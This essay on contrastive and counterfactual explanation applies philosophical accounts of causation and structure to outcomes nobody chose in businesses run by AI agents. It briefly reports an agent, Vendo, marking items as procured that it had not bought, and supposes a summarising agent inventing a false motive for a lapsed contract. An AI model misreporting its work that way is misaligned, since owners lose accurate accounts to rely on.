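# Contrastive and counterfactual explanation of outcomes that no one decided

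## What is an outcome that no one decided?

Contrastive and counterfactual explanation are two related ways of answering a why-question. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the other thing to happen instead. Philosophers developed both in their work on causation, and computer scientists later borrowed them to explain what automated systems do.

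An undecided outcome is one that several agents, rules or chance events produce, and that no one considered and chose. For example, a company can end up depending on a single supplier, or lose one it wanted to keep, without any person or committee having considered that result and chosen it. Most why-questions about organizations are answered by giving someone's reason for a decision, but an undecided outcome has no such reason. Human organizations have always had many of these outcomes. They deserve fresh attention because AI agents have begun to run whole businesses, and the owners will sometimes ask why one of these outcomes happened.

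### Some terms

An organization's *principal* is the person or body it acts for and answers to. For example, the owner of a corner shop is the shop's principal.

In ordinary use, an *agent* is an entity that can act intentionally, which is the definition the psychologist Malle (2010) uses in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*. AI engineers use the word more narrowly. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, with memory, planning and tools added, that repeatedly observes, acts and takes in the result. A program that reads last month's sales and files a demand forecast would be an example. To explain a firm's behavior, it is usually enough that the program acts on some considerations and takes no account of others, even if it is debatable whether the program acts intentionally in the full human sense.

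A *reason explanation* gives the consideration for which an agent acted. Malle's example is "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had fixed her car." This is true only if Anne had the repair in mind when she decided and saw it as reasonable grounds for an invitation. A *causal explanation* can cite anything that helped bring about the result, whether or not an agent considered it, as when a student nearly fails an exam because of poor preparation. Some causal explanations concern deliberate acts. If Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, her laziness contributed to her choice, but she didn't weigh it and conclude that she should stay at home.

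A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Ben had not fixed the car, Anne would not have invited him." A factor whose change would have changed the outcome, or its probability, is a *difference-maker*. The same factor is often both a reason and a difference-maker, but it can be only one of them. If Anne would have invited Ben anyway because it was his birthday, the repair was one of her reasons but made no difference. The remaining charge on her phone was a difference-maker if she could not have reached him without it, even though it was nobody's reason for acting.

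### A business run by AI agents

On November 9, 2026, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI announced Steve, a system in which a team of specialist AI agents runs small digital businesses while a human owner, the principal in the terms above, sets the direction and keeps the business-critical decisions. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), Steve now runs three businesses that Skyfall bought for the purpose. One has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to assess.

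Stanciuc also describes a small outcome that no one decided. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the deployment to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back, and the two kept passing it between them. Neither took responsibility for it, and one of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Each agent might have had some reason for each hand-off, but nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that either wanted the update to stall. Steve eventually changed its own rules, and a coordinating agent now steps in when agents disagree. This repair required finding an arrangement under which the loop would have ended, but not anyone's motive for the delay. The example is a single low-stakes anecdote from a company that was launching a product.

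Other companies also build firms the way Skyfall does. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the shops and cafés of Andon Labs, where a lead agent oversees sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says these businesses have no human decision-makers, though Andon Labs formally employs the people who work in its San Francisco store. The AI company Anthropic at first had a single agent, Claudius, run its experimental shop. That did not work financially, so Anthropic put a second agent above Claudius as "CEO" to put more pressure on it to perform.

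Many outcomes in such firms do have a decider. Luna, the AI manager of the Andon Labs store in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and first had to be reminded of it. The lateness was presumably Luna's reason. The reminder may also have made a difference, but it would be odd to tell the worker that they lost the job because of a reminder. Here the principal can sensibly ask for a reason and expect to get one.

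### How an outcome can lack a decider

The simplest way to get an outcome that no one decided is through a chain of local choices. Suppose a firm has eight suppliers of packaging. One agent drops the three slowest to shorten delivery times. A few weeks later, a second agent drops the two most expensive of the remaining five. A third drops two more whose safety certificates have run out. The firm now has one supplier, and would have none if that supplier's factory flooded. Each agent can give a good reason for what it did, but nobody has a reason for the firm's dependence on one factory, because nobody thought about it.

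All three agents in that story did their jobs properly. When agents make mistakes, the chain of events is harder to trace. Qi and colleagues warn that one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds of interaction and cause further failures that hide the original error. Lichtenberg describes the kind of mistake that could start this. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and marked items as procured that it had not bought. Vendo caught up by rushing to place orders the night before the event, but a second agent relying on its notes would have had no reason to order the missing items.

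Voting rules can produce a stranger result. Three agents must decide on a purchase that the firm should make only if the price is fair (A) and the goods will arrive on time (B). Each agent judges both conditions and votes accordingly.

| | Is A met? | Is B met? | Vote on the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
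| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

The purchase fails by two votes to one, even though a majority believes the price is fair and a majority believes the goods will arrive on time. Agent 2 voted no because of the delivery date and agent 3 because of the price, and each was in the minority on that point. If the principal asks for the firm's reason, there is none that a majority holds. This is the doctrinal paradox, which takes its name from courts, where a panel of judges can face the same problem over the elements of a legal claim.

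Counterfactuals about the vote are still easy to state. The purchase would have gone through if agent 2 had taken a different view of B, or if agent 3 had taken a different view of A. If agent 1 had changed position, the rejection would only have become unanimous.

Voting is the least clear-cut of the four routes, because two agents considered a rejection and voted for it, so the outcome was arguably decided. But the rejection had no decider at the level of the firm, and whether a firm has one depends on its procedure. Malle discusses the reverse case, from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A department of six is considering a job candidate. One member doesn't want to hire anybody now, two doubt that this candidate is the best, and one doubts that the candidate is available. If each member decided alone, four of the six would turn the candidate down. But the department settles each question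 by majority and binds its members to the results, so it makes the offer. Malle counts this as real group reasoning, in which the department itself has reasons for what it does. If the three purchasing agents had voted on A and B separately, they too would have approved the purchase, and the firm would have had reasons to cite.

Interacting defaults can produce an outcome without anyone making a choice on the day. A default is what a system does when nobody instructs it otherwise. Suppose a firm's ordering software cancels any order that the supplier has not confirmed within 48 hours, and the supplier's mail system holds routine messages until Monday morning. If an order goes out at six on Friday evening, the software cancels it at six on Sunday evening, while the mail system is still holding it. Each setting is sensible by itself, the two belong to different companies, and no one at either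 company decided to cancel Friday evening's orders.

The last route is chance. Suppose two suppliers tie on price and quality, and the firm breaks the tie with a random number. The firm may have had an excellent reason for using a lottery, such as fairness, but that reason would have applied equally if the other supplier had won, so it cannot explain why this one did. Chance can also be less visible. In Qi and colleagues' formal model of an agent, the next action can be a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the agent's plan, its reasoning and the context. The same agent, with the same information, might then act differently on a second run. When an outcome depends on chance, changing some factor may shift the odds without settling the result.

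### Didn't somebody write the rules?

The person who chose the 48-hour limit decided that Friday's orders should be cancelled only if they saw what the limit would do to those orders and accepted that. Otherwise, the limit is just part of the causal history of the cancellations, much as laziness is in the history of Kim's not voting. An engineer who noticed the clash in March and chose to leave it alone has made a decision, and the principal should ask for the reason. The same goes for an agent that places a hold on a contract in order to stop it from going through. So a principal can't tell from the number of agents involved that an outcome was undecided, and somebody has to check whether anyone foresaw or intended it.

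An outcome that no one decided can also arise without an elaborate organization. Malle separates jointly acting groups, such as a board that deliberates and decides together, from aggregate groups, whose members do the same thing independently. The people who walk past a café are an aggregate group. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on most days the café logs fewer than 10 purchases, and that on many of those days the fees for running the AI match or exceed the takings. Many people separately bought their coffee elsewhere, or bought none. They may all have had reasons, but hardly any of them can have been thinking about the café's finances.

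People naturally look for reasons behind what groups do, especially when they see the group as acting as one. In an experiment by Malle and Matthew O'Laughlin, participants explained the behavior of individuals and groups, and the researchers sorted the explanations into reasons and background causes. Reasons made up 71% of the explanations for individuals, 81% for jointly acting groups, and 62% for aggregate groups. In a follow-up, the shares were 66%, 86%, and 46%. Malle suggests that people may see a jointly acting group as even more of an agent than a single person.

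These participants were explaining human behavior, so extending the result to AI-run firms is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one. A network of agents with a single name, like Steve, looks from outside like one mind with one set of purposes, so its owner may well expect a reason for an outcome even when the network had none.

### The lapsed contract

An invented case brings several of these routes together. AI agents run a purchasing firm for a human owner. The firm has a contract with a supplier, and as the expiry date approaches there are two ways for it to continue:

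- The contract renews automatically if forecast demand is at least 100 units and there is no compliance hold on it.
- Otherwise it waits for a manual review. The review would have renewed it, but a contract that reaches its expiry date before the review takes place simply lapses.

The forecasting agent reported demand of 90 units, and the compliance agent placed a routine hold. The scheduling agent had earlier moved manual reviews from weekly to monthly. A weekly review would have come in time, but the monthly one came after the contract's expiry date, and the contract lapsed without any agent having considered ending it.

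The owner now wants to know why the firm has lost its supplier. If she questions the agents, she may get three honest answers: 90 was the best estimate, the hold was routine, and monthly reviews take up less time. None of these is a reason for letting the supplier go. But she, or an agent that writes her a summary, might combine them and conclude that the firm moved away from the supplier because demand was falling and there were compliance worries. That explanation would be false, because nobody made that judgment. But it sounds like prudent management, and an owner who believed it might not try to win the supplier back.

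She can instead ask why the contract lapsed rather than being renewed, and work out what would have had to differ in the forecast, the hold or the review calendar for it to be in force today. That question has an answer, quite possibly several, even though nobody decided anything. To ask it, she has to stop assuming that the loss resulted from someone's judgment.

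## What does the question "why this rather than that?" ask for?

The owner's question, why the contract lapsed rather than renewing, compares something that happened with something that didn't. Philosophers call the lapse the *fact* and the renewal the *foil*. They have disagreed for decades about what a correct answer to such a question must contain, and about whether every why-question has an implied foil. The dispute matters in practice when no one decided the outcome, because on some readings the owner is asking for somebody's motive, and there isn't one.

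### The foil changes the answer

A well-known example comes from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." (The story is apocryphal, as the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* points out.) Sutton's answer explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

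In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen makes the same point with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the foil is handing the apple back to Eve, but a bad one if the foil is eating some other fruit. He calls the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind the *contrast class*. People rarely spell it out, because the context usually makes it obvious.

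The lapsed contract has at least two natural foils. If the owner's foil is renewal, the answer can mention the forecast of 90 units, the compliance hold and the monthly reviews, since together these kept the contract from renewing. But she may suspect that the firm meant to drop the supplier, and ask why the contract lapsed rather than ending after a review. The forecast and the hold then no longer belong in the answer, because they sent the contract to manual review and would also have done so if a reviewer had gone on to reject the supplier. The relevant difference is that no review took place before the expiry date and no reviewer ever judged against the supplier. A weekly calendar alone would not have produced this foil, because a reviewer would have renewed the contract.

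### When the questioner wants a motive

A foil does not fully determine what a question asks for. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply sounds impudent because the father presumably wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company." If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would be exactly right.

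Van Fraassen therefore treats a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the fact, X is the contrast class, and R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of factor the questioner wants to hear about. A direct answer states that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that a further proposition A, which bears R to P and X, is true. Anyone who asks the question presupposes that the fact occurred, that none of the foils did, and that at least one proposition bearing R to P and X is true.

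Suppose the owner asks for the firm's reason for letting the contract lapse. There was no such reason, so her question has a false presupposition, and the right response is to correct it. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If they want to know what led up to it, he cites the milkman's clatter. If they want his motive, he says he had no real reason and got up from force of habit. The owner may not yet know that nobody decided, so it is still reasonable for her to ask for a motive. On van Fraassen's account, a question properly arises unless something the questioner already accepts rules out its presuppositions.

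The correction also tells her something useful. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which can include what that history does not contain. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, "just coincidence" is a real explanation, because it rules out a plot. In the same way, an owner who learns that no judgment against the supplier contributed to the lapse has learned something about why it happened, though she still doesn't know what would have saved the contract.

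### What the answer has to cite

One approach is to treat a question with a foil as an ordinary why-question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?" On this reading, the owner would have her answer once somebody had explained why the contract lapsed and why it did not renew.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton criticizes a two-step version of this idea, in which we explain the fact and then observe that the fact rules out the foil. If that were enough, whatever explained why the fact occurred rather than one incompatible foil would also explain why it occurred rather than any other. But suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he does unusually well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Similarly, the contract's lapse ruled out both renewal and rejection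 by a reviewer, but the two foils need different explanations.

*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) takes up another of Lipton's objections. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he prefers contemporary plays. That preference explains the choice between the two, but not why he went out at all, so he can explain "P rather than Q" without explaining P. John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replied that the preference does explain the visit. Gijsbers disagrees, I think rightly, since a preference is only a ranking. Somebody who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more has the same preference, and it would be bizarre to say that it explains why they went to the theater. For Gijsbers, naming a foil lets the explainer take for granted that one of the two things happened.

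Lewis keeps the foil and uses it to choose among causes. He proposes that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it does not explain the contrast.

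In Lipton's counterexample, Oxford invites Lewis too. The invitation from Monash then no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it still passes Lewis's test, because an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Similarly, suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith has paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis does not explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, yet it passes the test because it could not have caused paresis in Jones.

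Lipton proposes a *difference condition*, which says that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil's absence. The explainer therefore has to check what happened on the foil's side, such as whether Oxford invited Lewis or whether Jones had syphilis.

| Proposed explanation | Does it pass Lewis's test? | Does it pass Lipton's? |
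|---|---|---|
| Monash's invitation, when only Monash invited | Yes | Yes |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford invited too | Yes | No |
| Smith's syphilis, when only Smith had it | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | Yes | No |

Lipton acknowledges that he has no general definition of a "counterpart" and that fact and foil will seldom differ in only one way. Both problems affect the purchasing firm, where three agents' actions contributed to the lapse. His condition also works smoothly only when there are two actual histories to compare, but the owner has only one contract.

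A further difficulty is that the contract lapsed partly because no one reviewed it in time. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, ask why some absences explain an outcome and others don't. The milk went off because Clover failed to put it back in the fridge, not because the Queen failed to, although either could have saved it. They argue that the particular contrastive question should settle which absences count. People often ask whose job it was instead, which Lavelle and colleagues find too narrow because some absences are nobody's omission. Their approach suits the contract, because no agent neglected a duty to review it that week, but the missing review is still the difference between the lapse and a renewal by hand.

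In a 1994 article on fact and foil, Eric Barnes added the restriction that a contrastive question makes sense only if its fact and foil are possible endings of the same type of process. Without some such restriction, one could ask why Smith fell ill rather than Jones winning a raffle, and answer by citing Smith's syphilis, which has no counterpart in the history of Jones's losing ticket. A contract's lapse and its renewal meet this restriction because both are possible endings of the contract's term. Lapse and rejection after a review also meet it if the process is the firm's handling of an expiring contract, but not if the process is a deliberation, because the lapse was not the outcome of one.

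### One case or two?

Philosophers call a contrast *compatible* if both outcomes could have happened, as Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, and *incompatible* if they could not, as the contract could not both lapse and renew. Compatible contrasts are common in ordinary life. In an example from Lavelle and colleagues, Neil and Mary order the same meal and only Neil gets food poisoning. People will ask why he did and she didn't.

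Whether an answer explains an outcome also depends on the comparison. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis. "Because he had untreated syphilis" answers her question. If the question instead compares him with the other members of his country club, all of whom have had untreated syphilis, the same answer doesn't explain why he has paresis and they don't.

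Gijsbers argues that why-questions that compare two cases differ in structure from those about one case. Asking why Smith rather than Jones got paresis means asking for two explanations: why Smith got it rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. Both explanations use the same generalization about syphilis. Gijsbers calls this a *contrast of parallels*. The question "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" is about one case and needs only one explanation.

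A comparison of two actual cases can also mislead. In *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”*, a University of Turku blog post, the writer's friend has bought a house and the writer has not. The friend has black shoes and the writer has red ones, but this doesn't explain the contrast, because the friend would have bought the house even if his or her shoes had been red. The difference in their jobs does explain it, if the friend would not have bought a house on a philosopher's income. So a difference between two cases explains the contrast only if a counterfactual is true, namely that one of the outcomes would have changed without that difference.

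Lipton reaches a similar view by a different argument. Ideally, he suggests, we would compare Smith with how he would have been without the disease. We can't observe that, so we use Jones for the comparison instead. If we ask about Smith alone, we need a *backward* counterfactual about what would have been different earlier if the effect had not occurred, and such questions are often too vague to answer. A specific foil narrows down what would have happened instead, and a real comparison case holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about.

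Suppose the purchasing firm also had a contract for labels, with the same forecast of 90 units and the same routine hold as the lapsed contract, but it was due to expire the day after a monthly review and was therefore saved. Comparing the two contracts points to the timing of the review. A contract for tape with a forecast of 140 units and no hold would have renewed automatically, and comparing the lapsed contract with this one points to the forecast and the hold. Both comparisons are fair, but they identify different causes, so it matters who chooses the foil.

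### Asking what would have happened

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation should let us answer the question "what if things had been different?" by describing how the outcome depends on other variables. We can then work out what would have happened if someone had intervened to change one of them. If the owner knows the renewal rules and the actual forecast, hold and review calendar, she can see that a forecast of 100 would not have saved the contract by itself, because the hold would still have blocked automatic renewal. Weekly reviews would have saved it even with the same forecast and hold. This reasoning runs forward from causes to effects, which makes it easier to settle than a backward counterfactual, and it doesn't require a second contract.

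The computer scientist Tim Miller combines this approach with Lipton's difference condition in *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach*. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give the value of each variable as a function of others. Miller defines a contrastive explanation as a pair of different settings of the same variables, one that helped to cause the fact and one that would have helped to cause the foil. For the lapse and the renewal, ⟨monthly reviews, weekly reviews⟩ is such a pair. Miller defines a separate version for two actual cases, in which the second setting helped to cause what happened in the other case. This version suits the label contract and the lapsed contract, since both have a history that the owner can look up.

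### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel think a why-question is incomplete without a foil, a position called *contrastivism*. Temple, Carroll and others think contrastive explanations reduce to plain ones. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan reviews the arguments and finds that neither side succeeds.

The standard example against contrastivism is a piece of copper that burns green. Someone might want to know what produces the green flame without wondering why it isn't yellow. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is the absence of a green flame, but Shan finds this unsatisfactory because adding that foil seems to do nothing except rescue the theory. Non-contrastivists also face a problem, because even if they could translate every contrastive explanation into a plain one, the reverse translation might work equally well, and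 then neither form would be more basic.

Shan also discusses a later proposal by Gijsbers that the dispute is merely verbal. On this view, a full plain explanation would cover every possible contrast, and a contrastive explanation is part of it. Shan points out that nobody gives a full explanation in this sense, and so doubts that the distinction helps much in understanding scientific explanation.

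Naming a foil helps someone with a problem to fix, whichever side is right. Lipton imagines God fully explaining why your car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation would also be causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those might only disable the engine. It would be more useful to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

The distinction between plain and contrastive questions does matter when the outcome depends on chance. In the random tie-break between two suppliers, Lewis would say that we can describe the causal history of the winner's selection. But that history would have been the same up to the draw if the other supplier had won, so nothing explains why this one won rather than the other. Lewis holds that this is true of any chance process, however unequal the odds.

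Van Fraassen asks for less. An answer can be good if it favors the fact over the foils, even if it doesn't make the fact certain, and even if it makes the fact less likely. In his example, there are a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which have a probability of 9.9% each, and the fact is one of the ten. Given the answer, the fact's probability drops to 9%, but every other outcome's probability is now about 0.1%, so the fact now stands out. Suppose an AI agent picks suppliers partly at random, and an instruction made it much likelier to pick one supplier than any other. If it picked that supplier, Van Fraassen could accept the instruction as an explanation of why it did so rather than picking another, but Lewis could not. The instruction is still a difference-maker, because it changed the odds. In a fair tie-break, nothing would favor the winner on either view.

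### Where a decider comes in

Temple, Lewis, Lipton, Barnes, Woodward and Miller all allow for outcomes that nobody chose. Their accounts concern causes or dependence, which can involve a forecast, a calendar or a storm as well as a person's judgment. A rule can matter too, as Garfinkel argued with the example of a class graded on a curve. Van Fraassen's account needs a decider only when the relevance relation requires a motive. A foil may also involve a decider when the fact does not. For example, the owner may compare the lapse with a rejection, which a reviewer would have had to make.

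Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, comes closest to requiring a person. He models explanation on the way people respond to reproaches. If John leaves the dishes dirty and his roommate complains, John may justify himself or make an excuse. Khalifa thinks that a demand for explanation likewise challenges someone's right to a claim. Copernicus held that the Earth moves, and his critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift. Copernicus explained that they appeared fixed because they were much farther away than people had assumed. He was defending his theory, which he could do without having decided where the stars would be.

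An AI-run firm can meet Khalifa's requirement in the same way. Some person or agent has to take responsibility for the claim that the contract lapsed because of the forecast, the hold and the review calendar, and defend it if the owner objects. An agent that had no part in the lapse can do this.

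## Can rules and structure explain an outcome that no one chose?

Suppose an instructor decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. Alan Garfinkel, who invented the example, argues that she got it because her final was the best in the class, not because it was original and thoughtful. Ten of her classmates could also have written original and thoughtful finals without getting an A.

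The rule works by excluding most sets of results. If each student could get any of the three grades independently, there would be 3⁵⁰ sets, or about 7 × 10²³. The curve allows only about 3 × 10¹⁵ of these, roughly one in 230 million, and each contains exactly one A. Nobody can explain Mary's grade from her script alone, because she could have written the same words and got a B if Bob had written something better.

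A rule can produce an outcome that nobody considered. Suppose a firm starts with eight packaging suppliers, and its software drops the one with the lowest score at the end of every quarter. After seven quarters, one supplier is left. Whoever wrote the rule may only have wanted to encourage good service. The scores explain why each supplier left when it did, but the rule explains why only one remains, since different scores would still have left one. Explaining the outcome by the rule is a *structural explanation*, one that cites the rules, roles and constraints within which the parts acted.

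### Parts, wholes and positions

Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) builds a general account on Garfinkel's example. In her simplest illustration, she throws a ball with a dog treat stuffed inside, the ball rolls down a hill, and the treat ends up in a gully. The fact that the treat was inside a ball that rolled downhill is usually a better explanation than the treat's exact path. It would still have been true if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger, and it helps her decide what to do differently next time, such as throwing the ball the other way. If she had thrown a handful of loose treats, being part of the handful would not explain where any one of them landed, because loose treats don't constrain each other.

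In a social structure, people occupy positions, which Haslanger calls *nodes*. Lisa and Larry are equally talented and capable of looking after their new baby. They can't afford childcare, and women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn, so Lisa quits her job. She wanted what was best for her family, but Larry may have wanted that too, so her wish doesn't explain why she quit rather than he. Her position explains this, and also why other women in the same position tend to make the same choice, even if they have very different personalities.

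Haslanger uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between a *triggering cause*, which makes a process happen now, and a *structuring cause*, which makes it that process rather than another. For example, Clyde stood up at that moment because the Queen came in, but he stood rather than clapped because he was her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. When the purchasing firm's contract lapsed, the triggering cause was the arrival of the expiry date. The rule that unreviewed contracts lapse was a structuring cause, since under another rule the same date could have triggered an extension.

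Thinking about positions can also keep an owner from making a useless repair. The compliance agent's hold on that contract was routine. If the owner had replaced the agent with a different model with the same role and checklist, the new one would probably have placed the same hold.

### Is that the right notion of structure?

Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, agrees that there is more to explain than individual choice, but thinks Haslanger relies on structures that are too general. Haslanger explains Lisa's decision by the family, gender relations and wage labor. Sterken often prefers to cite local arrangements that could easily have been different. The review article *Social structural explanation* gives the example of whether Lisa's employer has a good parental leave policy. In Sterken's version of the ball example, the ball is light and the wind helps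 carry it into the gully. The explanation then has to include the ball's lightness, because a heavier ball might have stayed out.

For the owner of a single firm, Sterken's advice seems right. Firms that divide their work among specialist agents may tend to lose track of contracts, but that doesn't distinguish her firm from a similar one with weekly reviews. The review suggests treating broad structures as generalizations about local ones. Such a generalization would be useful to someone who owned 20 of these firms, 15 of which had lost contracts in this way.

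Ross's more basic objection, in *What is social structural explanation?* (2023), is that belonging to a whole explains very little. Jason loses his factory job because the city cancels the only bus that could get him there by 6 a.m. He belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but none of these memberships explains why he lost his job. Moreover, we should be able to change a cause without changing its effect at the same moment, but nobody can move the ball without also moving the treat inside it.

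Ross proposes that structure explains by acting as a *causal constraint*. A constraint is a cause in the interventionist sense, so changing it would change the outcome, but it has four further features:

- It limits which outcomes are possible.
- People often think of it as external to the process it limits.
- It is relatively fixed compared with the other causes.
- It guides the outcome rather than triggering it.

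In one of Dretske's examples, a switch controls when something happens, and the wiring determines whether a light shines or a bell rings. Structure and individual choice interact in a similar way, and the stronger the constraint, the less the choice explains. Jason's constraint was extreme. He had no bus and no money for alternatives, so he could not get to work however much he wanted to. Living five miles from the nearest grocery store and next door to a fast-food restaurant is a strong constraint, but it only makes one diet much easier than another and doesn't rule either out.

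The purchasing firm's renewal rules have most of these features, but they may not be very fixed. An agent can rewrite a software rule in seconds, and the scheduling agent had moved reviews from weekly to monthly. That agent chose the monthly calendar, so the owner can ask it why. Once the contract was waiting for review, though, the calendar constrained every agent that had no authority to change it. Ross similarly allows that public policies can be constraints, because people can change them but usually not in the time they have to choose among the options. She develops her account mainly for resources and material conditions and leaves norms to later work. A software-enforced rule seems an easier case than a norm, because nobody has to guess what it permits.

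### Many routes to the same outcome

The quarterly rule explains why the firm has one supplier without settling which supplier left when. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit introduced a term for explanations of this sort. In their example, which *Social structural explanation* recounts, someone heats a closed flask of water until it cracks. A *process explanation* traces the particular molecules that collided and how fast they were moving. A *program explanation* cites the boiling water and the closed flask, which more or less ensured that the flask would crack one way or another. ("Program" has nothing to do with software here.)

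Sterelny (1996) argues in *Explanatory pluralism in evolutionary biology* that high-level explanations sometimes preserve causal or counterfactual information that lower-level ones lose. Philosophers of biology contrast an *actual-sequence explanation*, which follows the events that occurred, with a *robust-process explanation*, which shows that other sequences would have ended the same way. A complete list of collisions in the flask would not show that other molecules would have cracked it if the ones that did had missed. Similarly, the owner can't learn from seven quarters of scores that different scores would also have left her with one supplier.

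Thalos (1998), in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations*, objects that Jackson and Pettit say little new about the metaphysical problem they set out to solve, which is how the social sciences can be legitimate alongside physics. An owner can use their distinction without solving that problem.

*Equilibrium explanations* also leave out how the outcome was reached. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik asks why the coffee on her desk is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. It is at 70 because her office is at 70 and the coffee has been there for hours. It doesn't matter that the coffee started at 170, and a glass of cold tea would also have ended up at 70. Potochnik finds this explanation attractive because it gives both what the temperature depends on and the range of circumstances in which that dependence holds.

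Elliott Sober argued that such explanations are not causal, because they don't trace any particular process. A standard example is that natural selection tends to produce equal numbers of males and females, whichever individual births bring this about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the interventionist reply that the equilibrium itself depends on parental investment. If one sex took more investment to produce than the other, the numbers could be unequal. The reply matters in practice, because an outcome unaffected by the day's events may still depend on a setting. If a shop's software restocks a shelf to 200 units every night, there will be 200 in the morning whatever the shop sold, but there would be 300 if somebody changed the setting to 300.

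Structure can affect an outcome regardless of the agents' reasons, or it can work by changing those reasons. The quarterly rule leaves one supplier whatever any agent thinks of the suppliers. But if the owner instructs every agent to put price first, her instruction changes what they consider, and she can expect "it was cheaper" to be among their reasons. *Social structural explanation* makes the same distinction between structures that work regardless of people's psychology and structures that work through it.

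### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Some outcomes would have come about by almost any route and others by hardly any but the actual one. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, gives a way to describe the difference. In simple cases, a claim that *c* caused *e* goes with two counterfactuals:

- If *c* occurred, *e* would occur.
- If *c* did not occur, *e* would not occur.

The causal relation is *insensitive* if the first of these would remain true under many changes in background circumstances, and *sensitive* if small changes would make it false. The stability of the second also matters, but less.

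When Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, the causal relation is insensitive, because the bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown slightly later or in a light wind. Woodward takes his example of a sensitive relation from Lewis, who wrote a strong letter of recommendation that got someone a job. The rejected candidates took other jobs, and so people met and married different partners and had different children. Without the letter, those children would never have existed, and so would never have died. In this sense the letter caused their deaths, but it would not have done so if any of many small details along the way had been different.

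Deciding which changes count as small takes some judgment. We don't call Suzy's throw a sensitive cause just because a steel barrier would have stopped the rock. Woodward suggests that adding something to a situation generally strikes us as a bigger departure than removing something from it. The judgment also depends on the subject. Economists worry if a generalization fails when people receive new information, but not if it fails when they have brain surgery. People who disagree about whether the barrier is far-fetched can still agree that it would have saved the bottle.

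Sensitivity also depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose that contracts go to manual review ten days before they expire, that reviews take place every 30 days, and that the reviewer renews everything. If expiry dates fall at random, a third of these contracts will get a review in time and the rest will lapse. The lapse of one particular contract is fairly sensitive, since an expiry date a few days earlier or later might have saved it. But if 12 contracts with unrelated expiry dates go to review in a year, the chance that none lapses is (1/3)¹², or less than one in 500,000, so the firm is almost certain to lose at least one. With weekly reviews it would lose none, because every ten-day wait would include a review.

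### When almost anything would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation is not much use if nearly everything qualifies as one. Suppose two suppliers offer the same price, and the purchasing agent accepts whichever offer arrives first. One arrives four milliseconds before the other. The losing supplier would have won if its message had been shorter, if a server had been less busy, or if its software had skipped a log entry. These explanations are all true, but they don't help the owner because the same change might make no difference next time.

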